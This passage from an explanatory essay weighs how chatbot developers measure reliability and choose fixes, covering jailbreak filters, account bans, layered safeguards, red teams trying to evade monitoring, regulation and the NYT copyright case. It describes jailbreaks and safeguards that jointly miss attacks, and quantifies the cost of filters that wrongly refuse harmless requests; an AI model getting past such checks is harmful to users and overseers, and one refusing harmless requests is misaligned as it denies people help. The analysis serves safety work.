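Frankl and colleagues also leave out the consequences of failure, though they say testers could apply their results separately to each level of severity. In their model, testers notice every failure and a fix never creates a new one. Neither assumption is safe for a chatbot, because automated judges miss harmful replies and training a model to refuse one kind of request can make it refuse others.

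An operational profile is also much harder to build for a chatbot than for a telephone exchange. Zhao points out that it would have to cover users' aims, languages, expertise and earlier messages, that privacy rules limit the available data, and that important groups of users may be small. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves deriving profiles from real chatbot use to future research.

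Misjudging the mix of questions users ask can considerably change a model's estimated accuracy. In Zhao's example, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. It would get about 87% of users' questions right if nine tenths of them resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, but only about 59% if those proportions were reversed.

Testers would also need to know how often people use each wording and format. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

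Zhao concludes that claims about reliability complement arguments about safety and security but can't replace them. In the paper's example, a company would release a customer-service chatbot only if it had 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes would end in a serious failure. If the conversations are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, 119 tests without a serious failure would be enough. But no number of tests on ordinary billing disputes could show that the chatbot would protect customers' data from a determined thief.

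It therefore makes sense for a developer to budget separately for accidents and for the most dangerous attacks, because with a single ranking, a guess about severity could shift all the money from one to the other.

### What a fix costs

A fix can also cause harm. In the invented example, a filter that blocks copied jailbreaks prevents about 45,000 units of harm a day. If it also blocks one in every 1,000 harmless messages, it will wrongly refuse a million requests a day. The filter is worth having only if the average wrongful refusal does less than 0.045 units of harm, or about 1/22 of the harm from a typical bad reply.

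The harm from a refusal varies too. Someone who wanted a limerick loses almost nothing, while a parent whose child has swallowed too much medicine may lose precious minutes. If the developer can reduce false alarms to one message in 100,000, the filter will wrongly refuse only 10,000 messages and will be worthwhile even if each wrong refusal does up to 4.5 units of harm. Reducing false alarms can therefore matter more than catching the last few jailbreaks.

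Developers also have to consider how much harm a given amount of work will prevent. Suppose a month's work could prevent 40% of ordinary failures, which would avoid 20,000 units of harm a day. The same month spent on optimised attacks might reduce their success rate only from 50% to 49%, which would avoid 10,000 units a day at the original severity. Working on ordinary failures would be the better use of the month, even though optimised attacks do ten times as much harm in total.

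Retesting adds to the work of fixing failures. Zhao notes that a change to a service's model, instructions, filters or routing can make earlier evidence of its reliability outdated. A team that releases a small fix every day may never have time to measure the reliability of the version customers are using.

Many companies lack the resources for any specialised defences. Raff and colleagues cite a study of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to build models that resist attacks.

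### Matching the fix to the failure

Different failures call for different fixes, and each fix has a gap.

| Failure | Suitable fix | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to ordinary users | Retraining on better answers | Can change other behaviour |
| Harm that builds up over a conversation | Monitoring whole conversations | May act after some harm is done |
| Copied jailbreaks | Filters and quick patches | People reword the text |
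| Many harmful requests from a few users | Account bans | Users open new accounts |
| A single reply that could help kill many people | Several safeguards that act before the user sees the reply | All of them may miss the same attack |

The bromide case belongs in the first row because the man made no harmful request for a filter to catch, and banning him would have made no sense.

Wang and colleagues argue that blocking every harmful reply is essential only when one reply could cause a catastrophe. For harms that build up over many requests, a company can look for patterns afterwards, ban the people responsible, and patch the weakness before others exploit it widely. This lets the company use slower and more accurate checks, including human review.

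Bans work best when a few people cause much of the harm, as with the small group behind WildChat's most popular jailbreak. They work less well against criminals who register accounts automatically, so Wang and colleagues recommend research on detecting people who run many accounts and on better ways to verify identity.

The developer of an open model can't ban someone who runs the model on their own computer, or patch a copy that has already been downloaded. Before release, the developer may therefore have to fix failures that a closed service could safely leave to monitoring.

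A second safeguard adds no protection if it misses every failure of the first. Suppose a model wrongly answers 2% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5% of harmful replies. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of harmful requests will get a harmful reply past both. If the filter misses all the harmful replies this model gives, the figure stays at 2%. For this reason, Wang and colleagues advise testing each safeguard separately as well as in combination. They also want red teams to attack the monitoring system by trying to complete a harmful task undetected.

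### What rules and company policies require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. It defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

A jailbreak that thousands of people copy from a forum is clearly foreseeable. A new optimised string is a harder case because nobody could have predicted the exact characters, though a developer can easily foresee that someone will run a search for one. The definition of foreseeable misuse sets no minimum frequency, so it helps determine which misuse a developer must consider, but not which to fix first.

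The Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice, describes one way to comply. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply in other ways, and the Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

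The chapter calls for scrutiny in proportion to risk, citing both the probability and the severity of harm. It says companies should also consider where trends in adoption and research are leading, so logs of past attacks wouldn't be enough by themselves. It encourages companies to reduce risks precisely, for example by making a model less useful for biological weapons without unduly weakening its help with medicine.

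The code's standard for testers is more specific. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers' methods should match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way its developer expects people to use it. Testers can, for example, adjust computing power, rate limits, tools and fine-tuning.

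This standard can make a test easier or harder. Testers would have to limit the number of queries to a closed service that bans suspicious accounts, but allow fine-tuning when testing an open model.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies for catastrophic risks use similar ideas. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a standard for models that could substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction. Red teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Help counted as dangerous only if it greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe compared with other available tools. The standard covered the attackers' resources, chance of success and added harm, but not the number of attackers.

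What counts as "consistently" is debatable, because attackers need different levels of reliability. A jailbreak that works only occasionally may not be enough for an attacker who needs correct answers to 40 questions in a row, but a single success is enough for one who lacks only one crucial step.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concentrates on harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible and "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause the same outcome without advanced AI. Both policies therefore let a company give low priority to a successful attack that yields only what an attacker could find elsewhere. Neither is much use for ranking everyday failures, such as bad medical advice, which fall far below their thresholds.

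### An argument about normal use in court

OpenAI has also used realism as a legal defence. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023 and presented examples of OpenAI's models reproducing Times articles almost word for word. In a February 2024 motion, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use, and fed the model parts of the articles it was trying to reproduce. OpenAI argued that normal people don't use its products this way. The newspaper's lawyers answered that they had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

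The opening paragraphs of a news article are natural text that any reader could paste into a chatbot. OpenAI objected that people rarely do this and that the Times had made many attempts. That objection is reasonable if the question is how many readers use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the Times, and the number of attempts is then important evidence.

It is much weaker if the question is whether the model has memorised the articles. A model is very unlikely to reproduce several paragraphs of a particular article by chance, so even one success in tens of thousands of attempts is strong evidence of memorisation.

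OpenAI's position in court is consistent with its huge automated search for jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons. Each copied article does limited damage, so frequency matters a great deal, whereas one successful biological attack could be a disaster. In November 2025, a judge in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A sample that large could show how often people really get newspaper articles from the chatbot, at least if it happens more than about once in seven million conversations.
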